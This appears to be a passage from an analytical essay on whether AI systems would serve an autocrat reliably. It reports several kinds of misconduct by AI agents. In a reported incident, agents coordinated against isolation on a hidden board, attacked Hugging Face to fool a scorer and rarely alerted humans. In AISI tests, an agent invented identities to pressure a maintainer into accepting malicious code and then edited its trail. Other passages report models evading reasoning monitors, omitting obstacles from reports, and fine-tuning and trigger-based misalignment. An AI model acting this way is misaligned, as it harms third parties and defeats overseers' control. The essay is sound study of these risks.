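The failure requires training varied enough to make the system competent and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues consider both requirements easy to meet in the real world. They expect systems to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

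In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which each needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though spare keys earned it nothing. An administrator trained during a shortage of trucks might similarly keep seizing trucks while the grain rots. The same mistake would be more alarming in a system that had learned to collect police powers.

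### Narrow training with broad effects

The agents in these games had goals that an observer could identify, but language models can also go wrong in a more diffuse way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied an effect they had reported a year earlier in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw.

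The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before the extra training. It advised a bored user to try expired medicine from the medicine cabinet and suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

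Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues' main test used only eight questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and they concede that it may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. They distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralization because the bad behaviour doesn't seem to serve any goal, but they leave the cause of the effect open.

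An autocrat has more reason than most employers to worry about this, because he may want his AI administrator to do disreputable work. If engineers train it to forge vote counts in one province, the experiments suggest it could become less trustworthy in other ways too, including towards the ruler.

However, the experiments suggest some remedies. When users in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the model infers behind its own answers. The ruler's engineers might limit the damage by stating in the training examples that he wants the forgeries and why, but a ruler who governs by hints would not want that in writing. The engineers could also mix the forgeries with honest work. One follow-up study found that broad misalignment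 appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and that further training on a few harmless examples reduced it.

Dilution may not help if the bad behaviour depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the request contained a particular word.

### Weaker code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike believes it has found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that millions of people can use. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of the client. With no description, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China,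 in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike describes the change as an increase of almost 50%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The company sells security products. It used another AI model to judge the code, but a person checked 85 of that model's verdicts on vulnerable code and found 91% of them accurate.

CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, including the blank one, and sent each task five times, so each description produced at most 250 answers. The Tibetan figure represents about 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 120 descriptions, some large gaps will appear by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its worst results, because it gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike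 does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) shows how easily such gaps arise. An automatic checker found 48 security problems in code that an OpenAI model wrote for a neutral user, and between 34 and 71 for users with various identities. Someone who published only the highest figure could have reported a 48% increase over the neutral user's code, assuming similar numbers of answers for each identity. The study found no systematic link between identity and security flaws. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 30.7 million pieces of code from seven models, none of them Chinese, though it measured the code's form and correctness, not its security. Differences between countries looked large at first but mostly vanished once the researchers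 allowed for sample sizes.

The only direct attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result appears to be an informal one by gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Four approaches, including one with 282 samples from an established security test, showed no noticeable difference in code vulnerability between two of the political triggers and a neutral prompt. But CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method, and the replicators had no security background. A commenter also noticed that about 85% of the code in one experiment was vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase.

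In May 2026 Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells AI evaluations, ran a related test on four newer Chinese models and one American one. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) says that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for users who seemed to work for the US government. Fox News reported that the increase was 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 5% for DeepSeek's model. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen found no proof that anyone had inserted the flaws deliberately.

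If the DeepSeek effect is real, its cause is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests emergent misalignment: political training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so to behave badly when they appear in a prompt. Alternatively, the model may react to disreputable clients in general. Tom's Hardware reported that, in figures CrowdStrike released two months earlier, the share of flawed code rose to 42.1% when the client was Islamic State.

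Research on how Chinese models answer political questions doesn't settle the matter. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that these models' refusals respond to Chinese domestic politics, but its design can't show why. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers on China-sensitive topics differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. How a company hosts a model may therefore affect the model's political behaviour.

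A model's behaviour can also depend on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. Engineers who tested an administrator in only one language could miss how it behaves in others.

CrowdStrike's result may be worse news for Beijing than for the United States, though American politicians have treated it as a danger to their own country. China governs Tibet, so an industrial control system there most likely belongs to the Chinese state or to a company under its authority. If political training did weaken the code, a model trained to distrust separatists has made the state's own equipment easier to attack.

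### Whom a loyal machine obeys

Loyalty training is tested hardest when people disagree about who rules. Suppose engineers have trained an AI administrator to obey the leader. Over ten years it has carried out 10,000 of his orders. He gave each one himself, as the lawful head of state, with a valid digital signature, and each helped keep the regime in power. The system could have learned any of four kinds of loyalty from this record: to the leader as a person, to the office he holds, to whoever has his credentials, or to the regime's survival.

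Then one of three things happens:

- The leader has a stroke and can't speak. His vice-president is the lawful deputy, but his chief of staff has the signing key.
- The leader dies. His son has the old key, the party has issued a new one to the prime minister, and the system accepts both.
- The leader is healthy but about to lose a party vote. He orders the system to arrest the central committee, which party rules forbid.

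| Loyal to | The leader falls ill | Two claimants have valid keys | The leader defies his party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Waits for him, or guesses what he would want | Backs the one he preferred, if it knows | Makes the arrests |
| The office | Obeys the vice-president | Backs whoever the succession rules name, if they are clear | Refuses, because the office has no such power |
| The credential holder | Obeys the chief of staff | Obeys both | Makes the arrests |
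| The regime's survival | Obeys whoever seems likeliest to hold the regime together | Backs the claimant likelier to do so | Depends on whether it thinks the arrests would help |

Each kind of loyalty can hurt the leader or his heirs. A machine loyal to the leader personally may run the country for months on his last orders while he is in a coma. One that obeys whoever holds the right credentials may send police to the palace on the son's orders and withdraw them an hour later on the prime minister's. A machine that protects the regime might conclude that the regime would be safer without its leader. If it also controls the police, its support will probably secure victory for whichever claimant it expects to win.

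We can learn little about a governor's loyalty from ten quiet years, and nothing about which of these four loyalties the machine has learned. It would obey all 10,000 orders under any of the four, so *P*(behaviour | goal) in Langosco and colleagues' formula is the same for each. Engineers who began by thinking each loyalty 25% likely should still think so.

The engineers would learn much more from one crisis. Suppose the probability that the machine would obey the vice-president after the stroke was 90% if it was loyal to the office, 40% if it was loyal to the regime, and 5% for each of the other two possibilities. If it does obey, the engineers should now think it 64% likely that the machine is loyal to the office and 29% likely that it is loyal to the regime. But by then the vice-president is in charge, and the engineers still can't be sure what the machine will do if the leader recovers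 and wants his job back.

Training may not be equally likely to produce each of the four loyalties. Since systems tend to learn simple proxies, a machine that learns mainly from a score may well learn to obey whoever holds the leader's credentials. Checking a signature is easy, and every training example contains one, whereas working out what keeps a regime in power is hard even for historians. Obedience to credentials is also the loyalty that would most help someone who stole them. A modern language model would be able to distinguish a leader from his key, but might not act on that distinction.

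Whether a wrong choice counts as misgeneralization depends on what the leader wanted. If he had told the engineers that the machine should serve the office, and their scoring reflected this, a machine that obeys the chief of staff has misgeneralized. If he never decided, there was no right answer for it to learn. Langosco and colleagues produced a similar ambiguity by training an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offering it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, but its training had not established whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape.

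The leader may have good reasons not to name an heir, because naming one creates a rival whom ambitious officials can gather around. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. Keeping the succession uncertain protects the leader, but it also means his engineers don't know who will succeed him.

### How officials chose in August 1991

Human officials face the same choice, as some did in the Soviet Union in August 1991. On 19 August, a group of senior officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over. Gorbachev was well, but was being held at his holiday home in Crimea. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so many of their orders came through the proper channels.

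In the August 1991 Soviet coup, a machine loyal to credentials would have obeyed the defence minister, who was one of the plotters. A machine loyal to the office of president might have obeyed Vice President Yanayev until it found out that Gorbachev's illness was a lie. A machine loyal to Gorbachev himself would have tried to reach him, but the plotters had cut his telephone lines. Loyalty to the regime would have given the least guidance, because the plotters claimed to be saving the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist four months later.

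Many officers avoided choosing a side immediately. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroops, carried out some of the plotters' orders while keeping in touch with their main opponent, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building where Yeltsin had taken refuge. The coup collapsed within three days.

These men could see the crowds in Moscow, ask colleagues what they planned to do, and carry out an order slowly while they waited for news. They could also bargain, since each side wanted their support. Yeltsin made Grachev his defence minister the following year.

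This flexibility helped to free Gorbachev, partly because officers were working out who would win. In another crisis the same calculation could have ended his rule, so a ruler shouldn't mistake flexibility for loyalty. Still, an official who waits before firing on a crowd gives others time to check whether the president is really ill, as the coup plotters claimed.

A capable AI system could do some of this, such as telephoning commanders, comparing their stories and insisting on speaking to the president. Bargaining is harder to build in, because the machine would need permission to trade its obedience for something, and few rulers would grant that. Unlike officers, who decide individually, copies of one model may also all change sides together.

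### Rehearsing the succession

Engineers could reply that they can train the machine on thousands of simulated crises instead of waiting for a real one. The coin experiments partly support this. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better once 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Results were weaker in a maze, where an agent whose reward had always been near one corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers spread the reward over quite a large area.

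Simulated successions would probably catch the crudest failures, such as a machine that obeys two claimants in turn, and may well be the best protection available to a ruler. But the researchers knew where the coin was in every level, whereas the engineers need the ruler to tell them whom the machine should obey in each crisis. The training examples would then contain his succession plan, which an engineer could leak to the heir or quietly change to benefit someone else. The plan could also go out of date as soon as the heir fell from favour.

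The engineers also have to vary the right features of the training situations. The coin agents trained on levels with varied obstacles and enemies, but this didn't help, because the coin was always in the same place. A thousand simulated coups in which the plotters are always generals may teach the machine to distrust generals and leave it unprepared for a plot by the leader's doctor. The machine may also recognise that the coups are simulated, as models often recognise tests.

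A claimant to power will try to deceive the machine about whom it should obey. If he knows how the engineers trained it, he can tailor false evidence to that training, such as a forged medical report or a fake video of the leader naming him as successor. Engineers can include forgeries in the training simulations, but only the kinds they have thought of.

A ruler who won't name an heir could instead have the machine suspend arrests in any disputed succession until the doctors and the party agreed on who was in charge. It would still deliver grain and keep the hospitals open. Engineers could specify and test this fairly easily. But the outcome would then depend on who still had soldiers willing to follow him, so the ruler would still need loyal officers.

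## One model in many posts: shared failures and coordination

A ruler who fills a thousand posts with copies of one model has only one agent to vet, but he can also lose all thousand posts at once. The copies share the same training, so a fault in one may appear in all of them at the same time, which is called a shared failure. For example, a human governor who keeps sending grain convoys to a city that rebels have taken loses only one province's grain. If copies of one model run every province, they may all make this mistake in the same week.

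### The same average and a much worse bad year

Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 2% chance of failing badly in any year, perhaps by stealing the harvest or joining a plot, and one official's failure doesn't make another's more likely. About 20 will fail each year, and the number will usually be between 11 and 29. The chance of 100 or more failures is below 10⁻³⁶, so the ruler can ignore it and plan for only a few dozen replacements a year.

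Now suppose one model fills all 1,000 posts and has a 2% chance each year of a shared failure. The average is still 20 failures a year (0.02 × 1,000), but all 1,000 posts fail together, on average one year in 50. The chance of at least one such year over a 20-year period is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The ruler could instead divide the posts equally among five unrelated models, each with a 2% chance of failing a year. The chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02⁵, about one in 312 million. But the chance of losing at least one block of 200 posts in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

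| Who fills the 1,000 posts | Average failures a year | Yearly chance of losing 200 or more | Yearly chance of losing all | Chance of losing all within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent officials | 20 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Five unrelated models | 20 | 9.6% | 1 in 312 million | 1 in 16 million |
| One model | 20 | 2% | 2% | 33% |

If the ruler can survive the loss of 200 posts, he is much safer with five models than with one. But if each model runs something he can't do without, such as the army's pay or the palace guard, using five raises his yearly risk from 2% to 9.6%. He should therefore spread out each model's posts, so that any office that fails is next to others that still work.

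The one-model example is deliberately extreme. Copies of a model share weights but work in different circumstances, so a fault that only frost triggers will show up first in the north. Engineers could then repair every copy before winter reached the other provinces, which is easier than reforming 999 officials. All 1,000 copies fail together only if the trigger reaches them all at once, as the leader's death or a faulty update would. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

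### Officials who desert together

The example also overstates how independent officials' failures are. One official's illness or petty theft may be more or less independent of another's, but disloyalty often isn't. A lost war or several months without pay gives a whole army a reason to desert at the same time.

Officials also watch each other. In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 riot. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the riot stops at one person. Officials deciding whether to abandon a ruler face a similar choice, so a government can look solid until shortly before it falls. In December 1989 the Romanian army fired on protesters in Timișoara but changed sides within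 a week, and the country's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was executed on Christmas Day.

A ruler with human officials also faces some chance of losing nearly everyone at once, and he can't estimate that chance by rehearsing a revolution a thousand times. But desertion has to spread from one person to the next, and he can sometimes stop it by paying the troops or arresting the first few deserters. When one AI model fills many offices, a fault in the model is present in all of them from the start.

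### Whether different models make different mistakes

The calculation for five models assumes they are unrelated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even models from separate developers may have the same weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between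 them.

More recent models show the same tendency. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Even the pairs that differed most in how they generate text shared more error than chance would produce, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models should therefore help a ruler, but the number of developers behind them would overstate how independent the models are.

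Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with AI agents and three programming languages. It could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same cases. The variety did help some of the time, since another 40 pairs showed no tendency to fail together.

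A poorer state could have particular trouble finding unrelated models. Developers often train new models on the outputs of a leading one, so five models with different national brands could have the same parent. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models with a common parent share more of their weaknesses.

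These studies concern exam questions, code and resistance to attack, so they don't measure how often two models would betray the same ruler. But they make it unwise to assume that models fail independently, and even a small shared risk matters a lot. Suppose a quarter of each model's 2% annual risk comes from something that affects all five, such as false documents in the text they all learned from. The chance of losing all 1,000 posts in a given year then rises from one in 312 million to about 0.5%, or nearly 10% over 20 years. That is still much lower than the 33% risk over 20 years with a single model, but the ruler now has to plan for losing every post at once.

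### Inspectors with the same blind spots

Shared errors also weaken inspection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one model writes, defends and tests. If the model has a blind spot, it can introduce a flaw while writing the software, overlook that flaw while defending the software, and fail to test for it.

Suppose an AI administrator issues 100 harmful orders in a year. An unrelated AI inspector that catches 90% of them misses ten. An inspector that shares the administrator's blind spot for half of the orders misses those 50, and if it catches 90% of the rest, it misses 55 in total. The ruler will see 45 corrected orders and may conclude that the inspection is working well.

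Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it marked an answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Human inspectors can be friends of the governor or take his bribes, but they don't usually share all his misconceptions.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

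Copies of a model can also go wrong together by communicating. The OpenAI model that broke out of a hacking test in July 2026 was running as a large number of separate agents. Many of them worked together to target Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

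*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

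Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their test, as early accounts said. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

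The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out so much work that nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received tasks that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for others. Agents could also be too obedient to each other. One hesitated because it thought its next step would do unauthorised harm, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

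OpenAI says the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents interfered with each other's work, and a few refused to take part. But 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

### Conspirators who don't inform

Human plotters find it much harder to recruit 700 people, because any of them might go to the police. If each has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Autocrats depend heavily on someone informing, which is why they pay informers.

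In about 1,300 records of agents' activity, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. If training makes a model unwilling to alert humans, copies of it will tend to share that unwillingness, so adding more copies to a plot may hardly increase the risk of exposure.

Some of the agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A ruler could address both problems by training his administrators to report each other and giving them a direct line to his office. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

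The fuller reports add little evidence that AI administrators would plot against a ruler. The agents broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, but they seem to have been trying to pass a test, not to replace the people in charge. They often reasoned about fooling the scorer and getting past automatic security checks, but very rarely about deceiving humans. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

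OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI thinks agents communicated where they weren't supposed to because it had trained the main model to collaborate. The agents also lacked the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A later test showed that adding these could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems by a factor of more than 100. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

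Impossible tasks are more common in an autocracy than in a well-run test. If a drought makes the grain quota unreachable in every province, a thousand AI administrators will have the same reason to look for a way around it. They might agree to report a false harvest and make their figures match. The ruler would remain in power, but he could no longer catch lies by comparing reports from different provinces, as he used to do with his governors.

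He might not find out for some time. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how important the agents' communication was. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the agents built another within days. The company connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

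The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

### Whether one ruler is easier to capture

An AI system might be able to control an autocracy by controlling the autocrat, without holding many posts itself. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that this makes dictatorships far more vulnerable than democracies to AI takeover. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and big companies. In an autocracy, he says, it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual".

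Suppose an AI summarises every intelligence report for the ruler each morning. It could include every rumour about the defence minister and leave out the evidence in his favour. If the ruler then arrested the minister, he would lose someone who could have warned him that the summaries were slanted. Eventually the AI might in effect choose which orders the ruler signed, even though every order still needed his signature.

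If an AI had a 50% chance of manipulating any one person or institution, it would have a 50% chance of capturing a state in which it needed to manipulate only the ruler. If it needed to manipulate five people or institutions, its chance would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But this again assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A democracy whose legislators, judges and editors all relied on the same model for their information would lose some of its advantage.

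One reply is that few autocrats depend on a single source of information. Ministers and security chiefs compete for the ruler's attention, and most would gladly expose any deception by the AI. After the Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri, Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the information that reached him. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia still managed to send him a letter about Sejanus's plotting. In AD 31 Tiberius used another officer, Macro, to bring Sejanus down.

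Rival services protect a ruler in this way only if they gather and interpret their own information. If three services use the same model to write their reports, he may read the same distortion three times and take it as confirmation. Harari says that Ceaușescu's security service, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height. He says a future dictator could watch people with cameras and AI instead. Many of those informers were probably unreliable, but a single AI would have had trouble controlling what they all said. Harari's argument therefore applies best to a ruler who has replaced most of the people who could contradict the AI.

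The ruler could also keep the most important decisions to himself. He might let the AI run the canals but personally order every arrest of a minister and every movement of troops. This would stop it from acting alone, but not from misleading him. If 2,000 matters a day need a decision and he can consider only 20, the AI that picks those 20 has a good deal of influence over the result. He would be better protected if he also heard regularly from people who had never seen its summaries.

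Harari's argument also depends on the AI being inclined to manipulate the ruler and good at it. The Hugging Face agents provide little evidence of that inclination. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first dropped it.

Rivals are probably a reasonable defence against capture by an AI for now, but they are the same ambitious men the ruler hoped to do without. The Roman historian Tacitus wrote that Macro later had Tiberius smothered.

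## Whether AI administrators would serve a ruler worse than officials

A ruler who doubts an AI administrator still has to compare it with the people he would otherwise employ, and officials like Sejanus and Macro set a low standard. The AI could be worse than they are in four ways: it could cause him greater losses on average, do more damage at its worst, have faults that go unnoticed for longer, or be harder to correct afterwards. It may be worse in one of these ways and better in the others.

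### Average losses and rare disasters

The governor of the grain province and his inspectors leave the ruler 11,000 tonnes short each year. Suppose an AI administrator loses only 500 tonnes in an ordinary year but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs 300,000 tonnes, as much as the province can spare in ten good years. Its average yearly loss is

0.98 × 500 + 0.02 × 300,000 = 6,490 tonnes.

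On average, the machine loses the ruler less than the governor does, though in its worst year it loses ten times as much as a governor could steal in his. The machine is better on average only if its yearly chance of disaster is below about 3.5%, and the ruler will have trouble telling whether it is. A machine with a 5% yearly chance of disaster would lose him more than 15,000 tonnes a year on average, yet it has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through its first ten years without one.

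Detection and correction matter most for faults that cause continuing losses. Suppose a governor's theft and a machine's fault each lose the ruler 1,000 tonnes of grain a month. Inspectors take 24 months to catch the governor and the ruler needs one more to replace him, so he loses 25,000 tonnes. The machine's logs reveal its fault after three months, but the engineers need another 12 to fix it because their first attempts fail. The ruler loses 15,000 tonnes, less than he lost to the governor, even though the machine was much harder to correct. If the machine had left the losses out of its reports and the fault had gone undetected for 24 months, he would have lost 36,000 tonnes.

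### People and models given dishonest orders

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine agents. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned the instruction writers more money. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4, and later gave the dishonest ones to three other language models. In a second version, the agents filed a tax return. The tax was 35% of what the person had earned in a short task, and it went to the Red Cross.

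Some people asked their agent to cheat as much as possible, by reporting only sixes or declaring no income. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of these instructions, while the models followed about 95% in the dice version and 60% in the tax version. Both nearly always followed instructions to be honest.

The models' greater obedience to dishonest instructions may help a ruler who wants election results forged, but only when the instructions come from him or someone loyal to him. Most of a ruler's orders reach a clerk through a minister, who may have plans of his own. In the tax version of the experiment, the victim was whoever collected the tax, which in an autocracy is the ruler. If his ministers gave 100 instructions to hide their friends' income from the treasury, human clerks who behaved like the people in the experiment would carry out 25 to 40 of them, and the models would carry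 out about 60.

The way a minister gives the order may matter too. In an earlier part of the study, 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. A minister with such a dial could do the same, so replacing every clerk with machines could leave the ruler with a more dishonest ministry.

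Köbis and colleagues found that warnings helped, especially a flat prohibition on misreporting added at the end of each person's instructions. A general reminder about fairness had much less effect on most of the models. The ruler could have software attach such a prohibition to every message a minister sends, provided the minister can't remove it.

These experiments measured obedience, and the stakes in the dice game were a few cents a roll. The human agents were American volunteers recruited online who had no reason to fear the person instructing them. A clerk who could go to prison for refusing a minister would probably refuse less often, which would narrow the gap with the models. The models, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now several generations old. No agent in the main experiments had a chance to steal for itself, and stealing is how the grain governor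 does most of his damage.

### Agents that went beyond their orders

A machine may also do things that neither the ruler nor his ministers asked for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

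Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

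The institute had made this sort of behaviour easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

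On 28 September AISI published results from a new simulated test, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

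Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This should worry a ruler who likes to leave things vague, because Greiser justified his proposal to kill 35,000 people by citing much the same answer from Hitler.

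The institute considers the main limitation of the test to be that Astra may have been aware of the simulation and behaved differently as a result. Neither exercise had a human comparison group, so they can't show that machines overstep more often than officials do. They do show a kind of overstepping that would be unusual in an official, in which a model stuck on a task invented several people to get past a stranger's objections.

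Other tests were more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four advanced models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases. Two of the models often refused to help with the safety research, but a ruler can see a refusal and give the work to someone else.

### Fewer faults and worse ones

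Astra shows that an AI model can improve on average but do worse in a stress test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73 in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. But in AISI's stress test, Astra completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

The two results are compatible because OpenAI simulated ordinary work, while AISI looked for a particular kind of failure with the filters off. A ruler who cared only about average losses would replace Sol with Astra, but one who cared mainly about the worst case might keep Sol, at least until he knew more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

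Even at Astra's lower average rate of serious flags, an AI administrator that set deliveries for 10,000 villages a day would give a ruler's inspectors about six serious flags a day to investigate. The flagged cases in OpenAI's simulation included using a service's credentials to read private messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. In a ministry, the equivalents might be reading another department's files or skipping a required signature.

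OpenAI has also decided against releasing a model partly because it overstepped. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company dropped a planned October release after the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised actions. Rulers face a similar trade-off between officials who give up when they meet an obstacle and officials who exceed their authority to overcome it.

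The decision is also evidence that people can correct AI systems. OpenAI found the faults before release and could keep using an older model in the meantime. A ruler who found the same faults in an AI system already running his provinces would have no such fallback if he had dismissed his officials.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, its safety report for the next version, on 17 November 2026. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. If these trends continue, machines could lose part of their advantage over officials in early detection of problems.

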